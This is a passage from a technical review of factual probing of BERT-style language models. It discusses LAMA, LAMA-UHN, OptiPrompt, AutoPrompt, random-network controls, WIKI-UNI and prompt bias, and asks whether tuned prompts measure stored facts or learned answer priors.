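| Type of relation | Relations | Most common training answer (%) | Naive Bayes (%) | AutoPrompt gain | OptiPrompt gain |
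|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −10.0 | −8.4 |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 23.2 | 28.6 | +14.1 | +21.7 |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 11.0 | 21.8 | +9.3 | +15.4 |
| All | 41 | 17.3 | 24.6 | +11.1 | +17.5 |

The order is the same in every column, but three groups are very few to compare, and the one-to-one group contains only two relations.

The individual relations give a better comparison. OptiPrompt gained an average of 43 points on the seven most lopsided relations and 12 points on the other 34, as you would expect if much of the gain came from the class prior. But a lopsided relation may also have had a poor template, as religion did, in which case a better question would raise the score too.

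OptiPrompt's gains also don't always match how well answers can be guessed from the training facts. Naive Bayes did very well on "manufacturer" and "member of", yet OptiPrompt gained only 1.8 points on the first and lost 3.1 on the second. The hand-written templates already scored 85.5% and 67.1% on these relations, so the training facts could add little. On "country", the most common training answer covers only about 3% of the test facts, but OptiPrompt still gained 26.5 points. The class prior can't explain that gain, which leaves better elicitation, name cues or both.

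The difference between the 24.6% and OptiPrompt's 48.6% does not measure recall, because BERT may also have stored some of the facts that can be guessed from the training facts. For example, Naive Bayes correctly gives Dutch as the native language of Jan van Krimpen, but so does BERT with the untuned, hand-written template. The baselines show that the information was available to the prompts, but only tests on a network, such as the controls with random weights, can show whether tuning uses it.

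### Name cues from pretraining and the LAMA-UHN filter

BERT had learned to associate names with places and languages before anyone tuned a prompt. In *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, the first version of the E-BERT paper, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) set out to measure how much these associations contribute to the LAMA score. They removed the facts that BERT could guess from a name and called the remaining facts LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

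The first of two filters, string match, deletes a fact if the answer appears in the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". It removed 81% of the manufacturer facts and 75% of the "named after" facts.

The person name filter covers birthplace, place of death, nationality, native language and languages used. It splits a name such as Jean Marais into its parts and queries BERT about each one, as in "Jean is a common name in the following language: [MASK]". For places and nationality, "city" or "country" replaces "language". If the correct answer is among BERT's top three for any part of the name, the filter deletes the fact. For example, the actress Christel Bodenstein was born in Munich, and BERT ranked Munich third for both of her names, so the filter deleted her birthplace. For native language, the two filters together cut 977 facts to 415.

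BERT-base's scores with the hand-written templates fell sharply on the relations that lost the most facts:

| Relation | All LAMA facts (%) | LAMA-UHN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 85.6 | 31.4 |
| Named after | 61.6 | 5.0 |
| Native language | 72.2 | 45.8 |
| Place of birth | 21.1 | 9.8 |

Poerner and colleagues have some evidence that the deleted facts were not simply easier, perhaps because they concerned better-known people. It comes from E-BERT, their modified model, which replaces the subject's name with a single vector trained on Wikipedia's text and links, so BERT no longer receives the spelling. On native language, E-BERT scored 85.8% before filtering and 81.9% after, so the remaining questions were not much harder for a model without access to the spelling. The vector brings in information of its own, so 81.9% does not measure what BERT had stored. On "named after", where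 the answer is usually part of the name, E-BERT scored only 8.8% even before filtering.

The fall in BERT's score still doesn't measure how often BERT guessed, because the filters delete any fact that could be guessed from the name, even if BERT had also stored it. They also keep people like Daniel Ceccaldi, whose Italian-sounding name suggests a wrong answer and could override a weakly stored fact. LAMA-UHN may therefore understate recall.

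### Which test detects which cue

Across all relations, the hand-written templates, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt each scored 9 to 11 points lower on LAMA-UHN than on LAMA, so OptiPrompt's lead over the hand-written templates fell only from 17.5 points to 16.6.

An optimized prompt could keep its lead on LAMA-UHN either by eliciting more stored facts or by having learned to guess from patterns in the training facts. The filters remove facts whose answers are visible in the name or were already associated with it by BERT, but the hand-written templates could exploit those clues too. Patterns that a prompt might learn from the training facts mostly survive. All 225 "member of" facts remain, because "FIFA" does not appear in "Ghana Football Association" and the second filter checks only people. So do 963 of the 975 continent facts, and Antarctica is still the dominant answer among them.

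Naive Bayes detects name cues in the probe training facts, whether or not BERT had already learned them. If hand-written templates score lower on LAMA-UHN, the fall shows name cues from pretraining, because those templates were not tuned on examples. If an optimized prompt scores lower, the fall could come from either source or both. For example, BERT may have linked Italian names with the Italian language before tuning, and tuning may have made it rely on that link more.

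### Invented names and newer models

Invented names are a cleaner test for cues from pretraining, because there is no fact to recall. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) generated names and checked that Wikidata had no exact match for them. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the query. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, confidently gave Ukraine as the country of citizenship for the invented name Serok Nuvrome. Llama 2, from 2023, confidently gave South Korea for Ha Songmin, another invented name.

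Saynova and colleagues also checked 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which researchers had used to study where models store facts. A shortcut could have produced the answer for 510 of them. The wording alone suggested the answer in 335 cases, the person's name alone in 155, and both in 20. As with LAMA-UHN, this shows that a shortcut was available, but the model may also have stored some of the 510 facts.

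Newer models still have these associations. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, compared large language models with classifiers trained specifically to assign names to 99 nationalities. The language models did better, and when they got the nationality wrong, they tended to get the region right. Such guesses could be mistaken for knowledge in any probe that asks where people come from.

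In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), swapping real names for invented ones had a mixed and unsystematic effect. But its questions are of the kind "After arriving in Germany, Alex heads to the country's political capital", where the answer depends on Germany and not on Alex. The result suggests that an irrelevant name does little to disturb recall. It leaves open how far a model relies on a name when the question is about the person.

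*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) compares current models' answers about public figures with their answers about matched invented names, and attributes only the difference to memory. This baseline matters even when testing whether a model can identify someone, because Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize 14–20% of the invented people.

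## Controls with randomly initialized models

Naive Bayes shows that the probe training facts contain clues to the test answers, but a tuned prompt might not pick up those clues. To find out, a tester can tune the same kind of prompt on a network with random weights, which has stored no facts because only pretraining ties "Dante" to "Florence". Suppose a tester gives random weights to a network with BERT's design and tunes a prompt on a thousand known birthplaces. If the prompt then gets 5% of the test birthplaces right, the network cannot have recalled them, so apart from lucky guesses, they came from patterns in the thousand examples.

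A high score on a random network shows that a method can teach, but a low score is harder to interpret. The method may teach very little, or it may teach a pretrained network easily but be unable to teach a random one.

### Earlier controls in probes of grammar

Researchers who study grammar met this problem first. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained classifiers to label words with their part of speech, using the internal vectors of LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. An LSTM with random weights scored only 3 points below the best trained network. The gap grew to 8 points on a much finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags. When Zhang and Bowman cut the classifier's training data to 1%, the random network fell below every trained one.

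Their explanation was that a random network still preserves information about its input. Different words produce different vectors, so a classifier with enough examples can memorize which combinations of words go with which tags. To check this, they trained classifiers to identify a neighboring word from a single vector. The classifiers were more accurate with vectors from the random network than with vectors from any of the trained networks.

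Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomized the answers. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. No network could have learned these tags in pretraining, so the classifier has to memorize them. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On vectors from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear classifier got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A classifier with one hidden layer did about as well on the real tags (97.3%) but memorized many more of the random ones (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5.

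Hewitt and Liang also found that a random network can be a misleading control when used alone. The linear classifier predicted parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the classifier relied more on memorized words when it used the untrained network.

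Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put the comparison in general terms. A control function is any operation that removes information from a network's vectors, such as replacing each one with a vector that identifies the word and ignores its context. They measure what the removed part was worth:

$$\text{gain} = I(T; R) - I(T; c(R))$$

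*T* is the tag, *R* is the network's vector, and *c(R)* is the result of applying the control function to *R*. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For parts of speech, estimated mutual information was higher for BERT's vectors than for the control in only five of eleven languages.

Pimentel and colleagues also rejected the distinction behind all these controls, arguing that it is a false dichotomy to ask whether a network encodes grammar or the probe has learned it. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so the vectors cannot contain more information about the tags than the sentence does, and a good enough probe could learn to extract all of that information.

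The same argument applies to facts. A full name usually identifies one person and therefore one birthplace, so in this sense the name already contains all the information about the birthplace. The output of a random network does too, provided that different names give different vectors. By this measure, BERT's output contains no more information about birthplaces than a random network's. A useful factual probing experiment has to measure something narrower, such as how accurately a probe predicts facts about Dante after training on other people. Pretraining can improve that accuracy.

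*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) applied control tasks to facts. It shuffled the answers to geographical questions among the places, trained a classifier or regression on the shuffled data, and repeated this ten times. Shuffling preserves how often each answer occurs but breaks any link between a place's name and its answer. Comparing against the shuffled version therefore controls for the class prior but not for cues in the names.

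### Three controls on BERT

In 2021, Zhong and colleagues adapted these ideas to tuned prompts. All their controls use the BERT-base architecture and the training facts that Shin and colleagues collected for AutoPrompt.

For the random-model control, Zhong and colleagues gave every weight a new random value and tuned prompts on the resulting model. For the random-embedding control, they randomized only the vectors that represent tokens. BERT uses the same vectors to score possible answers, so this scrambles both its input and its output. The layers in between keep their pretrained weights, but they no longer receive the vector they learned to recognize as "Florence", so the model can't retrieve facts about Florence. Zhong and colleagues added this control because they suspected that a fully random network would be too hard to tune and would therefore understate how much prompts can learn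 from the training data.

They also dropped the prompt and fine-tuned the network on the training facts, starting from each of the two randomized versions. Fine-tuning can adjust all 110 million weights, so it can learn patterns that a few prompt vectors cannot and gives a better estimate of how well the test facts can be predicted from the training facts.

Averaged over the 41 relations, the accuracies on LAMA were:

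| Method | All weights random (%) | Only embeddings random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 16.6 | 20.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 21.0 | 25.8 |

On pretrained BERT, AutoPrompt scored 42.2% and OptiPrompt 48.6%, so OptiPrompt's score on a network with no facts in it was about a third of its score on BERT.

Almost all of that 16.6% came from constant answers. The most common training answer for each relation accounts for 15.9 points of it. Always giving that answer, without using a network, scores a similar 17.3%. The main exception is the relation for the languages people use, where OptiPrompt scored 25.3% and the most common answer accounts for only 7.3 points. The prompt made the random network answer "English" for some people and "French" for others. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the choice depended on the names or was random.

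With only the embeddings randomized, OptiPrompt learned more than the class prior. It scored 45.8% on "member of", compared with 2.2% on the fully random network. On "applies to jurisdiction", the scores were 42.8% and 9.6%. That relation includes facts whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as the Governor of Tasmania belonging to Tasmania. BERT's pretrained layers may still be able to copy a token from the query to the blank even when its embedding is random. If so, some of the right answers in this control reflect a general skill from pretraining as well as the training facts, though none reflect stored facts about Tasmania.

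Fine-tuning scored higher on relations with strong name cues. It predicted 70.2% of manufacturers correctly when starting from fully random weights and 80.0% when starting from random embeddings, compared with 62.0% for Naive Bayes.

A transformer with random internal weights can still be taught if enough of its other parameters can be trained. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) froze the random internal weights of transformers, the same type of network as BERT, and trained only the embeddings. The networks still learned tasks that require memorization. OptiPrompt can change much less, because it tunes only a few vectors and uses the same ones for every subject. This may be why it learned little beyond the most common answer.

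### How one constant answer scores 72%

OptiPrompt scored 72.3% on "continent" with the fully random network, even though that network had no knowledge of geography. The score comes from how the prompt was tuned.

Suppose the prompt's vectors dominate the network's output so completely that the subject makes no difference. The network then gives each object *o* the same probability *q(o)* for every place. If *p(o)* is the share of training facts with that object, the loss that tuning tries to reduce becomes:

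$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{o} p(o) \log q(o)$$

This is smallest when the network's probabilities match the class prior, so that *q(o)* equals *p(o)* for every object. The network's most probable answer is then always the most common one, "Antarctica", which is correct for 705 of LAMA's 975 continent facts (72.3%).

The same thing happened on native language (60.1%), genre (55.3%) and religion (53.7%). On the two relations about capitals, where a constant answer is rarely correct, OptiPrompt got nothing right on the random network.

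### Why a zero does not clear a method

AutoPrompt scored zero on the fully random network for every relation. On pretrained BERT, however, its prompts for six relations almost always produced the most common training answer: "jazz" for genre, "midfielder" for sports position, "politician" for occupation, "IBM" for employer, "piano" for instrument and "bishop" for offices held. The zero scores therefore do not by themselves show that AutoPrompt cannot teach, or that all its right answers on BERT came from BERT.

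Zhong and colleagues attribute the zero to the difficulty of optimizing prompts on a random network. AutoPrompt can only choose among existing tokens, and pretraining makes some of them very useful in prompts. BERT has presumably seen "consecrated" near "bishop" many times, so putting "consecrated" in the prompt raises the probability of "bishop". A random network has no such connection between the words, so the search has few useful tokens to choose from. BERT's knowledge of language from pretraining thus makes it easier to teach.

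Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, measured how large this effect can be. They tuned a soft prompt of 200 positions to make GPT-2, a model that predicts the next token, label parts of speech. They ran it on pretrained and random versions of GPT-2, with the real tags and with a control task in which each distinct word had a random tag:

| Task | Pretrained GPT-2 (%) | Random GPT-2 (%) | Most common tag (%) |
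|---|---|---|---|
| Real tags | 94.3 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| Random tags | 74.5 | 7.7 | 6.6 |

The random tags cannot have been in GPT-2 before tuning, so the 74.5% result comes almost entirely from teaching. On the random network, however, the same prompt learned little more than the most common tag. Li and colleagues had first taken the poor results on the random network as a sign that prompts learn little by themselves, so the 74.5% surprised them. They suggest that a tuned prompt can steer a pretrained network to perform a new task, whereas noise in a random network interferes.

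Their two controls therefore support opposite conclusions about this prompt, with one giving 74.5% and the other 13.1%. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) had concluded that randomizing the answers and randomizing the network's vectors are equivalent ways to control a grammar probe.

The 74.5% shows that OptiPrompt's 16.6% is not a ceiling on what the method can teach, but it does not measure how much OptiPrompt teaches BERT about birthplaces. In the control task, words from the training sentences occur again in the test sentences, so memorizing them improves accuracy, while LAMA's test facts do not appear among the probe training facts. The GPT-2 prompt is also much longer and was trained on about 116,000 examples instead of 800.

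The limits of this control also weaken comparisons between models. On a reduced version of LAMA, Zhong and colleagues found that OptiPrompt scored 50.8% on BERT-base and 52.7% on BERT-large. On randomly initialized versions of the two networks, it scored 19.9% and 19.3%. Since the larger network was no better at picking up patterns when random, they suggested that BERT-large may really store 1 or 2% more of the facts. That holds only if the larger network also has no advantage in picking up patterns after pretraining, which the random versions cannot test.

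The random score also can't simply be subtracted from the tuned score, because BERT may well have stored some of the facts that a random network gets right, such as that a particular glacier is in Antarctica. Subtracting 16.6 points from OptiPrompt's 48.6% leaves 32.0%, close to the 31.1% that hand-written templates get. This would suggest that tuning recovered almost no additional knowledge only if BERT had stored none of the facts that the random network gets right.

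### Easy and hard facts

To see where the gains fall, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA by whether a fact could be predicted from the training data. They called a fact easy if at least one of three predictors got it right: Naive Bayes, the fine-tuned network that started from random embeddings, or the fine-tuned network that started from fully random weights. This gave 10,546 easy facts, and the remaining 23,493 were hard. On pretrained BERT, the methods scored:

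| Facts | Hand-written (%) | LPAQA (%) | AutoPrompt (%) | OptiPrompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |

OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points over the hand-written templates on easy facts, which other predictors can work out from the training data, and 8.7 points on hard ones. AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points on easy facts and 2.4 on hard ones. If tuning only helped BERT express what it had stored, there would be no obvious reason for the gains to be so much larger on easy facts.

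The percentages are averages over relations, so weighting them by the number of easy and hard facts does not give the overall score. For the hand-written templates, it gives 29.6% instead of 31.1%. The averages also give a few facts a lot of weight. "Capital of" has a single easy fact, which OptiPrompt gets wrong, and this lowers its average on easy facts by 2.4 points. If we instead count facts, using the scores for each relation, OptiPrompt gets about 6,200 more right than the hand-written templates. Easy facts make up less than a third of the test set but account for about 4,200 of these, or two-thirds of the gain.

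Individual relations show what the averages combine:

| Relation | Easy, hand-written (%) | Easy, OptiPrompt (%) | Hard, hand-written (%) | Hard, OptiPrompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports position | 1.3 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Record label | 6.2 | 81.5 | 12.4 | 15.4 |
| Religion | 0.0 | 96.9 | 1.4 | 53.0 |
| Continent | 34.0 | 99.9 | 3.0 | 50.7 |
| Instrument | 7.8 | 88.1 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

On sports positions, OptiPrompt gained almost nothing except on players whose position is the most common one. On religion, the hand-written template failed on nearly everything, while OptiPrompt got more than half of the hard facts right, even though none of them have the most common answer. LPAQA's rewording, "[X] who converted to [Y]", reached 35.6% on the same hard facts, so much of the gain on religion probably comes from a better question.

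On hard facts about instruments, accuracy fell from 7.5% with the hand-written template to 1.4% with OptiPrompt, because a prompt tuned to favor "piano" also suppresses correct answers that BERT would otherwise give. Accuracy on hard facts about the original network of a television program also fell, from 15.7% to 9.1%. An optimized prompt can therefore overstate a model's factual knowledge on some relations and understate it on others.

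The labels "easy" and "hard" reflect how well certain predictors did on a fact and don't show whether BERT had stored it. The hand-written templates used no training facts, yet they also scored much better on easy facts than on hard ones. With them, BERT could answer over 40% of the easy facts, on average, without any tuning, so a correct answer on an easy fact was not necessarily taught. Some of these answers may not be recall either, because the subject's name can contain the answer. For example, one easy fact is that the capital of Sarajevo Canton is Sarajevo. Another 791 easy facts are about manufacturers, and the hand-written template gets 94.7% of them right, but most manufacturer facts in LAMA contain the answer in the product's name.

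Some hard facts can also be guessed, which Zhong and colleagues concede they cannot rule out. Only 2 of the 702 facts about capitals count as easy, yet OptiPrompt got 11.8% of the capitals right, or about 83 facts, on BERT with random embeddings, where it could not use any stored fact about a country. At least 81 of those facts must be in the hard set. Zhong and colleagues missed them because they used the fine-tuned networks and Naive Bayes to decide which facts were easy, and did not include what the prompts could predict on the randomized networks.

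The 8.7-point gain on hard facts is still good evidence that tuning improved elicitation, because a constant answer could not explain any of it. Of the 8.7 points, 3.4 come from religion, continent and citizenship, three relations on which the hand-written templates got almost no hard facts right. Simply rewording the template got 31.9% of the hard citizenship facts right, compared with 39.0% for OptiPrompt.

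### Untrained baselines in recent studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly applied random-network controls to a model's internal vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after an experiment in which a brain scan of a dead fish appeared to show a response to photographs, turns the control into a statistical test. The tester runs the same probe on *B* random networks and calculates:

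$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

A small value means that random networks rarely match the trained one. The smallest possible value is about 0.01 with 100 random networks and 0.5 with only one. In the paper's test of sentiment probes on BERT, every layer clearly beat random guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks.

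The paper also probed for a kind of factual knowledge, the latitude and longitude of places, in Pythia-160m, a small open model. The token embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The pretrained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though the difference was statistically clear by the final layers. The random networks kept their pretrained embeddings, so the 38% includes information from pretraining. This control isolates what the layers add, whereas Zhong and colleagues had randomized the embeddings to measure the contribution of the training facts.

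The way a tester draws the random weights can change the result. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into many features, each active only occasionally. In Pythia models of up to 7 billion weights, features from random networks often scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained ones. The resemblance was closer when the random weights had the same mean and spread as the trained weights than when they were the models' actual starting weights. But features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in random models tended to respond to only one or a few.

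A pretrained model can also differ from a randomly initialized one even when the random baseline is large. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained probes to detect text that a model had memorized. Averaged over layers, the effect in a randomly initialized Pythia-70M was about three-fifths as large as in the pretrained model. But in the random model the effect was strongest in the first layer and had disappeared by the sixth, while in the pretrained model it peaked in the fourth and was still present in the sixth.

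Other controls show almost no signal. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in randomly initialized versions of three models with 4 to 7 billion weights. Of the 175 features it tested for, none reached the threshold in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between input embeddings that persist through the random layers.

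Outperforming a random network is weak evidence that a model has learned facts. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) compared language models with static word vectors, which represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it, regardless of the sentence it is in. Averaged word vectors explained about half the variation in places' coordinates and in the years when people died. Vectors built for specific people and places explained about 80%, as much as Pythia-2.8B did for coordinates and Llama-2-7B for years of death. A random network has none of these associations, so a model could easily outperform it after learning only which names tend to occur near which places and dates.

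## Tests that change the answer distribution or hide the subject

Probing a random network shows how much the probe can teach a model that has stored nothing. To find out how much BERT's answers come from the prompt's bias toward certain answers, researchers kept the pretrained network and changed the test, either by evening out the distribution of correct answers or by removing the subject from the query. If BERT recalls birthplaces, its answers should change when the people in the queries change, and it should have little basis for an answer when the query names nobody.

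### WIKI-UNI: the same relations with evenly spread answers

In 2021, Cao and colleagues built WIKI-UNI, a test set that covers LAMA's 41 relations but uses every answer to a relation equally often. For each relation, they drew 50,000 random facts with single-token answers from Wikidata, removed those whose answers were missing from the model's vocabulary, and grouped the rest by answer. They then deleted every group smaller than the median and cut every larger group to the median size. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, twice as many as LAMA.

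With the hand-written templates, BERT-large scored 30.36% on LAMA and 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. Its answers were almost as repetitive on the new facts as on the old ones:

| Averaged over relations | Share taken by the most common answer (%) | Share taken by the five most common (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, LAMA | 22.0 | 48.0 |
| BERT's answers, LAMA | 31.1 | 57.9 |
| Correct answers, WIKI-UNI | 1.7 | 7.8 |
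| BERT's answers, WIKI-UNI | 27.1 | 52.2 |

RoBERTa-large, a similar model from 2019, fell from 23.65% to 13.59%, and the five answers it gave most often covered 63.6% of WIKI-UNI. The correlation between BERT's answer counts on the two test sets was above 0.8 for more than half of the relations, whether the queries were hand-written or came from LPAQA or AutoPrompt. Cao and colleagues concluded that a prompt's score mostly measures how well the answers it tends to produce happen to match the test answers.

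### Hiding the subject

To see those preferences directly, Cao and colleagues replaced the subject with a second blank, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", and recorded BERT's probabilities for the last word. For more than half of the relations, this prompt-only distribution had a correlation above 0.6 with BERT's answers on WIKI-UNI, again with all three kinds of prompt. Cao and colleagues describe BERT's behavior as guided guessing, in which the prompt sets the likely answers and the subject has a moderate influence.

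A prompt template can make a model strongly prefer one answer even when the subject is hidden. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "[X] is affiliated with the [MASK] religion", for which BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90% with the subject hidden. BERT also answered "Christian" for Albanians, whom LAMA records as Muslim.

Xu and colleagues treat a uniform prompt-only distribution as the ideal, but even a model that had stored every birthplace should not produce one. If its probabilities are consistent, then for a template *t*:

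$$P(o \mid t) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid t)\; P(o \mid s, t)$$

The sum runs over the subjects *s* that could fill the blank. Books and encyclopedias mention many more people born in London than in a small town, so London should rank first when the query names nobody. This preference is harmless if naming Dante overrides it.

### Why the divergence from the test answers tracks accuracy

Cao and colleagues then compared each prompt-only distribution with the correct answers in LAMA. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution fits another. If *p(o)* is the share of test facts with answer *o* and *q(o)* is the prompt-only probability, it can be written as:

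$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{o} p(o)\, \ln \frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$$

Suppose the answer is Paris for 75% of the test facts and Rome for 25%. A prompt that gives Paris 10% and Rome 90% when the subject is hidden has a divergence of 0.75 ln(7.5) + 0.25 ln(0.278), or 1.19. A prompt that gives Paris 60% and Rome 40% has a divergence of 0.05. A model that ignored the subject and always gave the more likely city would score 25% with the first prompt and 75% with the second.

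On LAMA, the hand-written templates had an average divergence of 12.27 and an accuracy of 30.36%. For LPAQA's mined prompts the figures were 10.40 and 39.49%, and for AutoPrompt's searched prompts 10.27 and 40.36%. The order fits the argument, but these are only three averages. Cao and colleagues also give individual cases:

| Relation | Hand-written | Accuracy (%) | KL | Mined | Accuracy (%) | KL |
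|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | [X] is [MASK] citizen | 0.00 | 24.67 | [X] returned to [MASK] | 43.58 | 6.32 |
| Work location | [X] used to work in [MASK] | 11.01 | 19.07 | [X] was born in [MASK] | 40.25 | 2.21 |
| Instance of | [X] is a [MASK] | 30.15 | 22.98 | [X] is a small [MASK] | 52.60 | 13.98 |

Work location is the most telling case. The winning prompt, "was born in," expresses a different relation, so it cannot have won by expressing work location better. BERT might get credit for knowing where Dante worked by recalling that he was born in Florence, which is a stored fact but not the one being tested.

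However, a fall in divergence doesn't always mean that a prompt has matched the proportions of the test answers. Suppose that with a third prompt, BERT gives cities only a thousandth of the total probability, split 60/40 between Paris and Rome. The divergence is 0.05 + ln(1000), or 6.96. Rewording the prompt so that BERT names a city would remove nearly all of that divergence, and would be an ordinary improvement to the question.

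Citizenship looks like such a case, because the hand-written template produced adjectives instead of countries. The work-location template also produced answers of the wrong type. When Cao and colleagues put worked examples before it, the share of answers that were cities rose by 70.6 percentage points, so it must have been below 30% without them.

### Obscure facts and partial recall

WIKI-UNI may also contain harder facts, which could help explain the fall from 30.36% to 16.47%. LAMA's facts come with references to Wikipedia passages that express them, and BERT was trained on Wikipedia. WIKI-UNI's facts were drawn at random from Wikidata, which includes many subjects people seldom write about. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, criticize random sampling from Wikidata for this reason, citing the example of Umber Island, an Antarctic island in LAMA. Their test set also balances the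 answers but favors subjects with Wikipedia pages in several languages.

Xu and colleagues' results help to separate the two causes. They restricted BERT-base's answers to words of the right type, such as cities, and scored each prompt as usual. They also calculated the score from always giving the prompt's favorite answer, the likeliest one when the subject is hidden:

| Prompt | LAMA (%) | WIKI-UNI (%) | Favorite answer only, LAMA (%) | Favorite answer only, WIKI-UNI (%) |
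|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 37.1 | 20.0 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| LPAQA | 38.1 | 19.7 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9 | 20.6 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.7 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 1.7 |

The hand-written templates lost 17 points between the two test sets, and their favorite answers can account for at most about 5. Most of the loss must come from harder facts or from subtler guesses, such as using the sound of a name to choose among several common answers. OptiPrompt lost nearly 27 points, and its favorite answers could account for more than half of that loss. Those answers score 16.5%, close to the 17.3% from always giving the most common training answer, so with the subject hidden, OptiPrompt mostly reproduces the class prior of its training facts.

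The correlations between answer counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model that recalls some facts and guesses the rest would produce them too. For example, if a test has 100 equally common cities, and a model recalls 30% of the birthplaces and answers "London" for everyone else, it will answer "London" 70.3% of the time and each other city 0.3% of the time. If the model's prompt-only distribution puts all its probability on London, the correlation between the two distributions is exactly 1, even though the model recalled 30% of the birthplaces.

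Saynova and colleagues found signs that recall and guessing coexist in one model. They sorted predictions into exact recall, heuristics such as name cues, guesswork, and generic text completion. When they traced which parts of the network mattered for each type, they found that processing steps in the middle layers mattered for exact recall, while steps in the late layers mattered for heuristics and guesswork.

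Comparing results fact by fact avoids the problem with totals. In *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) recorded how highly the model ranked the correct answer with the subject present and with it hidden. The correlation between the two ranks was only 0.26 for hand-written templates, compared with 0.38 for AutoPrompt and 0.43 for P-tuning, a soft-prompt method. So the subject matters a good deal for individual answers, but tuning makes the prompt matter more. Among wrong answers, the correlation rose to 0.48 for P-tuning and stayed at 0.26 for hand-written templates, which suggests that preferences introduced by tuning caused some of the errors.

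### Tuned prompts and evenly spread answers

*P-Adapters* (Newman, Choubey and Rajani, 2021) used WIKI-UNI to test whether tuned prompts had only learned the distribution of the training answers. A P-Adapter is a small network that turns a user's question into a soft prompt for a frozen model. The paper compared several versions against plain questions and against an "oracle" that always uses the P-tuning prompt for the correct relation.

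On BERT-base, the oracle fell from 49.6% on LAMA to 23.8% on WIKI-UNI. New wordings lowered the P-Adapters' accuracy far less than WIKI-UNI did. The version that adds a soft prompt in front of the question fell from 42.5% to 41.5% on new wordings and to 19.3% on WIKI-UNI.

But the score on the plain questions, which involve no tuning, also fell from 15.7% to 6.9%, a loss of 56% compared with 52% for the oracle. If the oracle's advantage had been mostly a learned class prior, the oracle should have lost a larger share of its score than the plain questions did. The comparison is rough, because Newman and colleagues gave every fact equal weight, and Wiland and colleagues point out that 7 of the 41 relations supply over half of WIKI-UNI's facts.

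Newman and colleagues also dispute the claim that the subject hardly matters. One P-Adapter rewrites the whole question, including the subject's name, and scored only 25.8% on LAMA. Leaving the name's vectors unchanged raised its accuracy by 13 points.

The WIKI-UNI test, labelled "OOD Objects" (out-of-distribution), changes how often answers occur but does not exclude answers that appear in the training facts. A prompt tuned on people born in Florence may still be tested on facts whose answer is Florence. Qin and Eisner's split is stricter because it rules out this overlap.

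Wang and colleagues changed the training facts instead. They cut the two most common answers for each relation down to the frequency of the third and tuned the prompts again:

| Model and method | LAMA, before and after (%) | WIKI-UNI, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, P-tuning | 49.4 → 48.8 | 22.3 → 22.5 |
| BERT-base, prefix-tuning | 47.5 → 42.3 | 21.8 → 21.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, P-tuning | 44.8 → 42.5 | 19.2 → 19.4 |
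| RoBERTa-base, prefix-tuning | 45.8 → 40.7 | 20.5 → 21.4 |

Prefix-tuning adds trained vectors in front of a hand-written template. A weaker class prior explains the lower scores on LAMA better than the reason Wang and colleagues give, which is that there were fewer training facts. If that were the main reason, scores on WIKI-UNI should have fallen too, but they barely changed. A class prior helps on LAMA but is useless on WIKI-UNI, where every answer is equally common, so weakening it would lower only the LAMA scores.

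### Training prompts to fail without the subject

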